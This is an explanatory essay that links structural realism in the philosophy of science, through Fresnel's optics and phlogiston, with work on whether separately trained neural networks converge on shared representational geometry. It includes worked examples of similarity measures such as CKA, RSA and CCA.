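# Structural realism and the convergence of representational geometry in neural networks

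## Background: realism about theories and representations in neural networks

Structural realism is the position in the philosophy of science that we should accept the relations a successful theory describes among unobservable things, but withhold judgement on what those things are in themselves. Its defenders developed it for physics, where scientists have often kept equations after abandoning the picture of the world that first came with them. In machine learning, researchers have found that separately trained neural networks tend to arrange the same inputs in similar patterns, even though the numbers inside the networks have no obvious resemblance. A few authors have begun to compare the two cases, and judging the comparison requires some philosophy of science and linear algebra.

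### Two arguments about successful theories

Alan Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, defines scientific realism as the view that "science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it". Most philosophers want a more specific definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* separates three commitments: the world exists independently of our minds; scientific claims should be read literally, so that a claim about protons really is about protons and is true or false; and our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including the parts nobody can perceive with unaided senses. Realists usually defend only mature theories, preferably ones that predicted something new, and they claim only that these theories are approximately true, since even a very good theory is probably wrong somewhere. There is no generally accepted definition of approximate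 truth, so the position remains somewhat vague.

The main argument for realism is that our best theories make very accurate predictions, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theories were far from the truth. Their accuracy would make sense if they were roughly true, so realists conclude that they probably are. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, after Hilary Putnam's 1975 remark that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science "a miracle".

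The antirealist Bas van Fraassen replies that success needs no such explanation. Scientists throw out theories that fail, so the surviving ones work, much as surviving organisms are well adapted. This explains why the theories we have kept are successful, but it is less clear that it explains why a particular theory works, which is what realists want to know.

Colin Howson and others object that the argument ignores base rates. Suppose a test for a disease never misses a case but wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, testing a thousand people produces one true positive and about a hundred false ones, so someone who tests positive has roughly a one per cent chance of being ill. A theory's success is like a positive test, and we do not know what share of candidate theories is roughly true. John Worrall replies that the objection misrepresents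 the argument by forcing it into a probabilistic form. He may be right, but a realist still has to consider how easily a false theory can succeed.

False theories have often been successful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces Larry Laudan's 1981 list of examples, which includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, the caloric theory of heat and the optical ether. Laudan thought that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still take to refer to something real, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose central terms do not. The pessimistic induction is the argument that, since so many successful theories turned out to be false, our current successful theories are probably false too.

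This is a weak induction. There is no agreed way of counting theories, so the ratio of six to one is little better than a guess, and the argument ignores how much better the evidence is for present-day medicine than it ever was for the four humours. But a few good cases from Laudan are enough to damage the case for realism, without any counting. Stathis Psillos, himself a realist, reads Laudan's cases as an attack on the link between success and truth. If physicists could predict the behaviour of light from a theory of an ether that does not exist, then success is not the reliable sign of truth that the no-miracles argument needs.

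Many realists have responded by becoming selective. They argue that only some parts of a past theory were responsible for its successes, and that later theories kept those parts, but they disagree about which parts these were. Henri Poincaré gave one answer in 1900, when it was fashionable in Paris to call science bankrupt and its history "ruins accumulated on ruins". He thought that the relations expressed in a theory's equations survive. For example, Augustin Fresnel's laws for the reflection of light came out of an ether theory, and they reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetism under a quite different interpretation. Worrall revived this answer in 1989 as structural realism, hoping to do justice to both arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) recounts.

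### What a representation is

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes on the results. These results are called activations, and there is one for each of the layer's units (or "neurons"). Training adjusts the weights until the final output is useful. If we feed the network n inputs and record one layer's d activations for each, we get a table with n rows and d columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as this table.

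"Representation" here means a table of activations, which is a thin sense of the word. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that philosophers of mind require more of a representation. A pattern of activity that occurs whenever a dog is in view also occurs with a certain pattern of reflected light, and perhaps with a horse in bad lighting. Neither the correlation nor anything else in the table determines which of these the activity is about.

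Here is an invented one, for a layer with two units and three input words.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 0 |
| wolf | 5 | 5 |
| jellyfish | 0 | 10 |

Each row is a point in a plane. "Dog" is a distance of 5 from "wolf", "wolf" is about 7.1 from "jellyfish", and "dog" is about 11.2 from "jellyfish". These distances make up the layer's representational geometry for the three words. Large models have thousands of units in a layer, so nobody can draw the points, but the distances are calculated the same way.

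We have no reason to expect unit 1 in one network to do the same job as unit 1 in another, so comparing their activations directly makes little sense. Researchers instead ask whether words that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

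### Why the coordinates are partly arbitrary

There is a stronger reason to distrust the raw numbers. If the next layer of the invented network computes a single output, unit 1 plus twice unit 2, it gets 5 for "dog", 15 for "wolf" and 20 for "jellyfish". We can then rotate the plane by about 53 degrees, which turns each pair (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b), and change the next layer's rule to minus unit 1 plus twice unit 2.

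| Input | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| wolf | −1 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| jellyfish | −8 | 6 | 20 | 20 |

Every activation has changed and every output is the same. So are the three distances.

This works for any rotation or reflection. If h is a row of activations, W is the matrix of weights applied to it, and Q is the rotation or reflection matrix, then (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because QQᵀ is the identity. The next layer therefore receives the same input as before. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, applied such rotations to activations from an 896-unit layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The squared difference between the original and rotated coordinates grew to about 700,000, while two measures that depend only on similarities between inputs did not change, to machine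 precision.

Large language models are transformers, in which each block adds its output to a running list of numbers that all later blocks read, so we cannot rotate a single block and leave the rest alone, but we can rotate everything together. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that the predictions do not change if we apply a rotation Q to the matrix that turns words into vectors and to the output weights of every block, and Qᵀ to the input weights of every block and to the final readout.

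The proof requires the normalisation between blocks to commute with rotation. RMSNorm, a common kind, meets this requirement because it divides each list by its length, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, another kind, first subtracts the average, and this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. They also used the theorem to shrink Llama-2 70B. They rotated its activations so that the least important directions lined up with coordinate axes, then deleted those axes. This removed up to 25 per cent of the model's parameters while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on a set of test tasks.

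The arbitrariness is only partial, though. Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU would erase the −1 and −8 in the rotated table, and the next layer could not recover them. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which linear changes made before such a step can still be undone after it. For ReLU, the only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. They checked this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer just before its ReLU, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy considerably more than a random reordering and rescaling. The axes at such a layer are therefore not entirely arbitrary, and individual units may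 still mean something.

Rotation is only one of the changes to a representation that can leave the network's function the same. If the next layer begins with a weighted sum, its weights can undo any invertible linear change, including one that stretches an axis tenfold and so alters the distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, but argue that we should disregard rotations and not stretches, partly because stretching the activations changes how a network learns. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't come from the function the network computes, so choosing distances as "the structure" of a representation already involves a judgement.

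### The parallel, and an early difference

This report examines a parallel between the relations that a later theory keeps from an earlier one and the relations that separately trained models share. In this parallel, Fresnel's equations correspond to the distances between a network's representations, and his ether corresponds to their coordinates.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the machine-learning researchers Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and relate the idea to convergent realism, the thesis that science is getting closer to the truth. Their evidence includes measurements showing that language and vision models agreed more as they became more capable. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the two kinds of model align "because they're both shadows of the same world".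 Two 2026 papers, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, have reopened the question of which relations converge.

This is close to a no-miracles argument based on agreement instead of success, and it has a familiar gap. Psillos concedes that continuity between past and present theories does not establish that they are converging on the truth. The realist must also argue that truth best explains the continuity. Landau and Keren make a similar point about networks, arguing that the measurements are compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, whatever the world behind the data is like.

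*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) explicitly makes the connection to structural realism. It compares the question of whether structures are discovered or constructed with the question of whether networks uncover the factors that generated their data or merely build useful features. Culcu also classified five machine-learning papers by their implicit philosophy and found that none was structural realist, but this is weak evidence about the field because the sample was small and one person did all the coding.

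Neural networks mostly coexist, rather than replacing one another as scientific theories do. The survival of Fresnel's equations is impressive because Maxwell's theory contradicted Fresnel's about what light is. Two language models in use in the same year don't conflict in this way. If one network places "dog" at (5, 0) and another places it at (3, 4), the difference in coordinates is not a contradiction about dogs. Coordinates look more like a choice of notation than like a discarded posit such as the ether, and if so, it is hard to see how a pessimistic induction could apply to them.

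Models also learn from overlapping data. When several models train on the same dataset and grow more alike, they may only be fitting its quirks more closely. Agreement between models with different training data is better evidence about the world, and agreement between a text model and an image model is better still. Agreement between successive theories in physics is not independent either, because physicists know the old theory when they construct the new one and often try to recover its equations as a special case.

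### Morality

Models also form representations of the moral claims people make, so one can ask whether the structural realist's attitude carries over to morality. Asking this requires a few terms from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. A moral realist holds that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. In stronger versions of realism, these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. An error theorist agrees that moral claims purport to report facts but holds that none of them is true, which is roughly an atheist's view of claims about God. An expressivist denies that moral claims purport to report facts. On A. J. Ayer's early version of this view, to say that stealing is wrong is to voice disapproval of stealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) classes such views as forms of non-cognitivism. A relativist holds that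 moral claims are true or false only relative to a person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains that relativism is not simply the opposite of realism, because someone could believe that different castes have different duties and that this is an objective fact.

The comparison leaves three questions open. Do individual axes converge across networks, or only relations? Are the convergent relations features of the world, or of the data and training methods? And would taking the same stance towards moral representations involve any commitment that these metaethical views do not already cover?

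## What Worrall's structural realism asks us to believe

Worrall's case for structural realism rests largely on the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's. Much of the later dispute is about exactly what survived this change, so it helps to work through the example with numbers.

### From the ether to the field

When Fresnel began working on light, the dominant theory treated it as a stream of particles. Fresnel thought it was a wave in an ether, an elastic solid filling all of space. He concluded that the ether vibrates at right angles to the direction the light travels, as a rope does when someone shakes one end. In Maxwell's theory, decades later, light is an oscillation of electric and magnetic fields. Maxwell still pictured an ether, but later physicists dropped the ether altogether, so nothing remains of Fresnel's elastic solid.

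His equations for reflection did survive. When light strikes a pane of glass, some of it bounces off and the rest enters the glass and bends. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. Stemeroff (2022), in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, recounts the derivation. Fresnel assumed conservation of energy at the surface and continuity of the vibration across it, added the known laws for the angles, and worked out the height (or amplitude) of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming wave's height. Apart from signs, which depend on convention, this fraction is tan(i − r)/tan(i + r) if the vibration lies in the plane that contains the ray and the perpendicular, and sin(i − r)/sin(i + r) if it is at right angles to that plane.

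When light passes from air into glass with a refractive index of 1.5 at an angle of incidence i of 45 degrees, Snell's law, sin i = 1.5 sin r, gives an angle of refraction r of about 28.1 degrees. So i − r is about 16.9 degrees and i + r is about 73.1 degrees. Intensity is proportional to the square of the amplitude.

| Direction of vibration | Ratio of amplitudes | Share of intensity reflected |
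|---|---|---|
| In the plane | tan 16.9° / tan 73.1° ≈ 0.092 | 0.85% |
| At right angles to it | sin 16.9° / sin 73.1° ≈ 0.303 | 9.2% |

The amplitude is the distance the ether moves in Fresnel's theory and the strength of the electric field in Maxwell's, but the ratios are the same in both. Hendrik Lorentz derived them again from electromagnetic principles in 1875.

The equations also led Fresnel to discover that total reflection shifts a light wave's phase. When light inside glass strikes the surface at a shallow enough angle, none of it gets out, and the formulas give complex numbers of size one. Fresnel guessed that the angle of each complex number was the size of the phase shift, and he confirmed this by experiment. A structural realist can fairly point out that he made this discovery by taking the mathematics seriously.

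### The argument and its premises

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism but were afraid to ask*, find two steps in Poincaré's argument. He first observes that Fresnel's equations predict optical phenomena as well as they did before Maxwell. He then argues that the equations are more than practical recipes because they express real relations, although "something which we called motion, we now call electric current". For Poincaré, such names stand for objects that will always be hidden from us. His reasons were partly Kantian. He identified the hidden objects with Kant's things in themselves, but thought that we could know them indirectly, through their relations. His other historical example was Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, some of whose equations were kept after scientists stopped believing that heat is a fluid.

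Worrall never directly endorses the Kantian part. In Frigg and Votsis's reconstruction, his argument has four premises, which in simpler words are these:

1. When one theory replaces another, only the mathematical formulation and the observable meaning of the terms carry over.
2. The mathematical formulation captures the structure of whatever the theory is about.
3. If part of a theory carries over, it is probably at least roughly true.
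4. If part of a theory does not carry over, it is probably false, or nearly so.

Worrall concludes that we should believe a theory's structure and not the rest. He says that Fresnel "completely misidentified the nature of light", but that Fresnel's success was no miracle because his theory "attributed to light the right structure".

For the beam at 45 degrees, then, a structural realist believes that something in the light really stands in the ratios 0.092 and 0.303, but that we should suspend judgement about whether it is a moving solid, a field, or something nobody has thought of yet. The structural realist takes the same attitude to Fresnel's theory, to Maxwell's, and to whatever physicists believe now.

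Psillos defends Fresnel more simply, by saying that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg defended a similar view in 1982, arguing that a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce it. Laudan replied that this makes reference far too easy. By the same reasoning, Aristotle was referring to paths through curved spacetime when he wrote about the natural motion of bodies.

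Worrall thinks it misses the point to argue that abandoned theories referred to real things, and he seems to be right. The pessimistic induction threatens our descriptions of the world, and a false description is still false if it was about something real. Even if Fresnel was referring to the electromagnetic field, he described it as an elastic solid, and it isn't one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the word "atom", which scientists kept although modern atoms have much less in common with the indivisible particles of antiquity than the field has with the ether.

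### Three attitudes to structure

Neither Poincaré nor Worrall defines structure. Frigg and Votsis use the standard definition from set theory, on which a structure is a set of objects together with some relations, and a relation is simply a list of which objects stand in it. Three people of different heights, ordered by "taller than", have the same structure as three books of different prices, ordered by "more expensive than", because we can pair each person with a book so that one person is taller than another exactly when the first person's book costs more. Such a pairing is called an isomorphism. An equation specifies a structure in this sense because it picks out a set of combinations of numbers, and the set doesn't indicate whether those numbers describe ether, fields or the price of books.

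Epistemic structural realism is the view that structure is all we can know about the unobservable world. This is more restrictive than it sounds in the common summary, that we know the relations between things but not the things. An ordinary realist who believes that mercury is denser than iron claims to know what being denser is. On the strict epistemic view, we know only the formal features of such a relation, such as that if a is denser than b and b is denser than c, then a is denser than c. Worrall applies the restriction only to unobservable things, so angles and brightnesses are exempt.

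Bertrand Russell reached a similar view in 1927 from a different starting point. He thought we have direct access only to our perceptions, and he inferred the structure of the outside world from the structure of those perceptions, on the principle that relations among perceptions mirror relations among their causes. In *Is Structural Realism Possible?*, Psillos (2001) calls this the upward path to structural realism and rejects both it and Worrall's downward path, which starts from full realism and weakens it.

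To argue from a network's representational geometry to the structure of the world, one would have to infer something about the causes of internal states from the states themselves, which is much closer to Russell's path than to Worrall's. The argument would therefore need some version of the mirroring principle. Frigg and Votsis give an evolutionary defence of a related principle, that different perceptions have different causes. If the same tiger produced a different perception every time, they argue, recognising it and getting away would be a miracle. This supports trusting the perceptions of animals that have survived, but a defender of the corresponding claim about networks would have to say what in training plays the same role as natural selection.

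Ontic structural realism is the view that structure is fundamental and that there are no hidden objects with natures of their own, or at least none that are prior to the relations. James Ladyman distinguished it from the epistemic version in 1998, partly because Worrall's own text was ambiguous. He argued that the epistemic version hardly helps with theory change, because if a theory still refers to all the old unobservable objects and we are only more modest about describing them, a scientific revolution still changes what we think exists. Ontic structural realists also appeal to quantum physics. Exchanging two particles of the same kind makes no difference to the physical situation, which makes it hard to regard them as individuals.

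Ladyman means modal structure, which includes what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Newton used the tidal effect of gravity to explain why we always see the same side of the Moon. General relativity has replaced his theory of gravity, but physicists still accept that explanation and the predictions that go with it.

Many philosophers find it hard to see how relations could exist without anything to relate. Psillos argues in *The Structure, the Whole Structure, and Nothing but the Structure?* that structures need objects, and the survey *Ontic Structural Realism* expresses doubt that present physics shows structure to be fundamental. Worrall's argument from the history of optics doesn't require structure to be fundamental either. Even if every equation had survived every scientific revolution, we could not conclude from this whether there are objects standing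 in the relations the equations describe.

Van Fraassen is a structuralist but not a realist. He argues that science describes only structure, because scientists represent the world with mathematical models and mathematics describes objects only up to isomorphism. But for him, accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about what we can observe. He can accept that a light meter will register 0.85 per cent of the beam without believing anything about what the beam consists of, or even about its unobservable structure. Chakravartty (2004) points out in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism* that a realist has to do more than cite an equation that survived a change of theory, because instrumentalists accept the equation too.

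### Is the Fresnel case typical?

Fresnel's equations passed into the new theory unchanged, which Worrall admits is unusual. More often, an old equation survives only as a limiting case of a new one. For example, the Newtonian formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the square of the velocity, almost agrees with the relativistic formula at low speeds. At a tenth of the speed of light the Newtonian value is about 0.75 per cent too low, and at half the speed of light about 19 per cent too low.

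Worrall thinks this kind of survival is enough to show that the old theory had the structure approximately right, as long as the old equation closely approximates the new one wherever scientists had tested it. Michael Redhead, who is sympathetic to structural realism, worries that numerical agreement can conceal a large change in structure. In quantum mechanics, multiplying position by momentum gives a different result from multiplying momentum by position, while in classical mechanics the order makes no difference. The discrepancy disappears in the classical limit, but an algebra in which order matters is not isomorphic to one in which it doesn't, however close the predictions are.

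Parts of Fresnel's own programme did not survive even as mathematics. He suggested that a prism separates colours because the atoms in the glass weigh down the ether at regular intervals. Augustin-Louis Cauchy developed this into a wave equation, which implied that light of higher frequency always bends more. But in 1862 the physicist Leroux found that iodine gas bends red light more than blue. Maxwell's replacement theory gave atoms natural frequencies of vibration, and his wave equation contains different terms from Cauchy's.

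Stemeroff concludes that Cauchy's description of the structure was lost, but thinks a structural realist can accept this, since Cauchy and Maxwell both used a wave equation with extra terms. Their formulas for the refractive index are also similar, because well below an atom's natural frequency Maxwell's is a series in even powers of the frequency, much like Cauchy's. Both similarities are real, but they are different candidates for the retained structure, and neither is the equation Cauchy wrote down. If we can choose the level of description after seeing both theories, we will nearly always find something they share.

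### Can we separate structure from nature?

Psillos has made the most detailed objections to Worrall. One is that equations alone predict nothing. To get 0.85 per cent out of the tangent formula, somebody has to say which angles i and r stand for. This is true, but Worrall can answer the objection, because he keeps the observable meaning of the terms along with the mathematics.

Psillos also argues that Maxwell's theory inherited more than equations from Fresnel's, including the conservation of energy and a geometrical analysis of the rays at the surface. Votsis argues that these principles are entirely structural. He may be right about these two, but if structural realists count every principle that survives as structural, their first premise can't be false and the history of science can't support it.

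A more serious objection is that there is no line between structure and nature. When physicists tell us what something is, they list its properties and give the laws it obeys, and it is unclear what else there is to know about its nature. Fresnel and Maxwell agreed, for instance, that the vibrations of light are transverse, at right angles to its path. We could call this a relation between two directions, and so part of the structure of light, but it also seems to tell us what kind of wave light is.

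Frigg and Votsis reply that the formal definition draws a sharp line between structure and everything else. Structure is then whatever a list of related objects determines, and the meaning of the relations is not part of it. This answers Psillos, but a claim about structure in that sense is so weak that it may be almost empty. This is Newman's objection, which needs its own section.

Chakravartty takes nearly the opposite position, using Redhead's distinction between abstract and concrete structure. A house and its blueprint have the same abstract structure but not the same concrete structure, which requires the same kinds of properties to stand in the same kinds of relations. Chakravartty thinks that realists should aim for concrete structure, and accepts that knowing it involves knowing something about the natures of things. A body's mass, for example, disposes it to accelerate in a certain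 way under a force, so when we learn how masses and forces are related, we learn something about what mass is.

David Papineau has complained that restricting belief to structure in this sense is no restriction at all. Chakravartty answers that careful realists have been moving towards structuralism for years without using the name, and that we can still separate the properties our instruments detect from the extra ones that theorists add. For light, we would believe in the directions and intensities of the beams but not in the ether. This position is sensible and would have been the right advice in 1823, but it gives up the idea that natures are hidden from us. Worrall seems to need a notion of structure with more content than the formal one and less than Chakravartty's, which is hard to find.

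### Hindsight and the case of phlogiston

A reader of Worrall's examples might suspect that "structure" just means whatever survives a scientific revolution. Structural realism would then be true by definition, but useless as advice, because nobody could know what to believe until the next revolution was over.

Frigg and Votsis doubt that Worrall meant this, because he thinks we have to test his position against history. Votsis has since improved the argument. He says we should believe part of a theory because it produced successful predictions, rather than because it survived, and that those predictions are also why we should expect it to survive. A historian could then ask which parts of Fresnel's work, as it stood in 1823, produced the successful predictions. People can still disagree about the answer. Psillos, for example, believes that the ether was essential to Fresnel's successful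 theorising.

Stemeroff has a different worry about hindsight, that the same symbols need not represent the same thing. Fresnel's ratios describe what happens at the surface of the glass, but an experiment also involves a lamp and a screen, and the two theories give different accounts of how light interacts with matter. If we use modern physics to fill in what Fresnel left out, we may be imposing continuity on the history instead of finding it there. Stemeroff thinks Worrall can account for the step from Fresnel to Maxwell by claiming only a general wave-like structure. But once quantum theory is included, he sees no single physical structure that all the theories describe.

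This seems too pessimistic about reflection. We can measure the incoming and reflected beams with the same instrument, and most of how it works will cancel out of the ratio. But a ratio of two measured brightnesses is observable, so van Fraassen believes in it too. Relations that survive more securely may therefore give us less information about anything unobservable.

Chemists before Antoine Lavoisier held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Their theory is a harder test, because phlogiston does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia nevertheless counts the theory as a case of retained structure, following work by Ladyman and Gerhard Schurz.

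| Process | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | Gives off phlogiston | Takes up oxygen |
| Breathing | Gives off phlogiston | Takes up oxygen |
| Heating a metal until it turns to powder | Gives off phlogiston | Takes up oxygen |
| Smelting an ore into metal | Takes up phlogiston | Gives off oxygen |

The phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory both treat burning, breathing and the powdering of metals as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse. It was a real discovery that a burning candle and a rusting nail have something in common. The phlogiston chemists stated this grouping openly, so Lavoisier's admirers did not have to read it into their work afterwards. They also drew up affinity tables showing which substances combine most readily, and chemists could reinterpret these tables in Lavoisier's terms.

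So structure can survive even when a theory has no equations and its central entity is abandoned. But the example helps Worrall less than it seems to. Anybody can watch the processes in the left-hand column, so an empiricist can accept that they belong together. The translation also fails in places. Metals get heavier when they turn to powder, which we would expect if they take something up but not if they give something off. Someone who classes the grouping as the theory's structure, and the prediction about weight as a mistake about natures, is probably relying on knowing which of the two turned out to be right.

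### When a claim of retained structure is worth making

Anyone who claims that structure carried over from an old theory to a new one has to specify that structure, preferably from the old theory alone. Fresnel and Maxwell agree that light is some sort of wave and on the two reflection ratios. The agreement on the ratios is far more impressive because it could have failed in so many ways. When we compare neural networks, we specify the structure by choosing a similarity measure, and claiming that all the distances match is much stronger than claiming that the neighbour relations match.

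We also need a mapping from the old structure to the new one, and a demonstration that it preserves the relations in question. For reflection, we replace the amplitude of the ether's motion with the amplitude of the electric field, keep the angles the same, and derive the same ratios from Maxwell's theory. For phlogiston, we replace giving off phlogiston with taking up oxygen, but the weights come out wrong. The mapping must have some justification besides the match it produces, since with enough freedom we could match almost anything. Researchers who compare two networks usually have such a justification, because they feed both networks the same inputs and know which point in one corresponds to which point in the other.

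Finally, the structure must have led to successful predictions that were not built into it. Fresnel used Snell's law in his derivation, so agreement with that law doesn't count as evidence. His tangent formula falls to zero for glass at an angle of incidence of about 56 degrees, where the angles of incidence and refraction add up to 90 degrees. This fits measurements David Brewster made in 1815 and is better evidence, although Fresnel could have aimed for a result that was already known. The phase shifts he predicted for light reflected inside glass are stronger evidence still.

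An equation can also survive because physicists designed the new theory to recover it, as they often do. In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post even proposed that any acceptable new theory should reduce to its predecessor wherever the predecessor had passed its tests. Similarly, if engineers train one network to imitate another's representations, the resemblance between the two geometries shows that the training worked.

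## What similarity measures compare and what they ignore

When we say that two networks share a structure, the similarity measure determines which structure we mean. A measure takes two tables of activations for the same inputs and returns a single number. Klabunde and colleagues describe more than thirty measures, and different measures can return very different numbers for the same pair of tables. Five of these measures recur in the debate about convergence.

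Similarity measures differ mainly in what they ignore. Formally, a measure m is invariant to a set of transformations if m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), ψ(Y)) for all φ and ψ in the set, so we can transform X and Y differently without changing the score. Klabunde and colleagues want a measure to be invariant to exactly those transformations that leave the representations equivalent, so somebody has to decide which ones do before measuring anything. A rotation seems harmless for most layers, but some word embeddings have axes with a built-in meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", which a rotation would scramble.

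### Four inputs, changed in three ways

Suppose a layer with two units maps four inputs to (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). We can compare this layer with three altered copies.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Second axis halved | Second axis stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| C | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1) | (0, 20) |
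| D | (0, −2) | (1.41, −1.41) | (0, −1) | (0, −20) |
| Distance A–B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance C–D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| The other four distances | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 20.02 |

The rotation preserves every distance, but no new axis matches an old one. Each new axis has an absolute correlation of 0.45 with the first old axis and 0.89 with the second. The other two copies keep the axes but change the distances.

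### Laying one representation over the other

The most direct way to compare two tables is to transform one to fit the other as closely as possible and measure the remaining difference. The result depends on which transformations we allow. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a setting that ranges from strict to lax.

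At the strict end we may only reorder the units, which amounts to matching them one to one. If we also allow rotations and reflections, we get the orthogonal Procrustes distance,

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, taken over all orthogonal matrices Q,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the rotated copy the distance is zero, because we can simply rotate it back. For the halved copy, C and D each miss their targets by 1 and no rotation does better, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41.

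This version is sensitive to overall size. If we doubled every activation, the distance from the original would be 3.16, although the shape would be the same. Williams and colleagues therefore also define a version that divides by the sizes and gives an angle, where 0° means the same shape. The halved copy is 18° from the original and the stretched copy is 24° from it. Matching units one to one gives the same two angles, but the rotated copy is then 45° from the original.

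Williams and colleagues prove that these are metrics, which means they satisfy the triangle inequality: two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The usual scores based on the other methods below don't guarantee this. The guarantee presumably matters for the claim that many networks are approaching one common representation.

### Comparing the relations within each representation

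Alternatively, we can avoid aligning the networks at all. We first compute how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, and then compare the two sets of results. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks, does this with dot products. After subtracting the average from each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator of CKA equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one network times their dot product in the other, although the formula appears to compare units with units. CKA is therefore high when the pairs with large dot products in one network also have large dot products in the other. Rotations don't change the dot products, and the denominator cancels any overall change of scale, so CKA ignores both.

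CKA is exactly 1 for the rotated copy. For the halved copy, XᵀY has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 4 + 16 = 20. The denominator is √68 × √8, or about 23.3, so CKA is about 0.86.

The stretched copy scores 0.97, and would still score 0.97 if we stretched it further. This is because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most, and the original already varied mostly along the second axis. But A, which was almost as far from B as from C, is now ten times as far from C as from B. A CKA score close to 1 can therefore hide a large change in the directions in which the inputs vary less. Another version of CKA replaces dot products with a similarity that decreases with distance, which puts more weight on close pairs, but Kornblith and colleagues found that it gave similar results in most of their experiments.

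Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in 2008 as a way to compare brain recordings with models. We list the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and compute the correlation between the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(distances in X, distances in Y).

Researchers usually correlate the ranks of the distances. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that RSA then responds only to the order of the distances, not their size.

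If we use ordinary distances and correlate their ranks, the rotated and stretched copies both score 1, since A–B is still the shortest distance in both and C–D the longest. The halved copy scores 0 because A–B now ties for the longest distance, which exactly cancels the agreement about C–D. If we correlate the distances themselves, the halved copy scores 0.53. If we instead measure distance by the angle between two points as seen from the origin, it scores 1, because opposite points are still opposite and perpendicular points are still perpendicular. An RSA score therefore means little unless the paper states which distance it used and whether it correlated distances or ranks.

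Even the invariance to rotation depends on these details. A common distance is one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations. Computing the correlation means subtracting each input's average activation, and rotation changes that average. After the 45-degree rotation, both of A's activations are 0.71, so they don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

### Ignoring every invertible linear change

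Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) asks how well weighted sums of units in one network can match weighted sums of units in the other. The first canonical correlation is

ρ₁ = max corr(Xu, Yv), taken over all weights u and v.

The second is the highest correlation between new weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first ones, and so on. The CCA score is the average of these correlations. Since we are free to choose the weights, rotating, stretching or shearing the activations doesn't change the score, so all three altered copies score 1.

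The next layer's weights could undo any such change, but Kornblith and colleagues object that ignoring all of these changes discards information that networks share. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large directions of variation, but CCA scores a match between small directions as highly as a match between large ones. CCA also cannot distinguish typical representations once a layer has as many units as there are inputs, which is the neural counterpart of Newman's objection.

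Two variants of CCA are meant to be less sensitive to noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, so stretching the activations can change the score by changing which directions it discards. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. It calculates these weights unit by unit, so it isn't even invariant to rotation.

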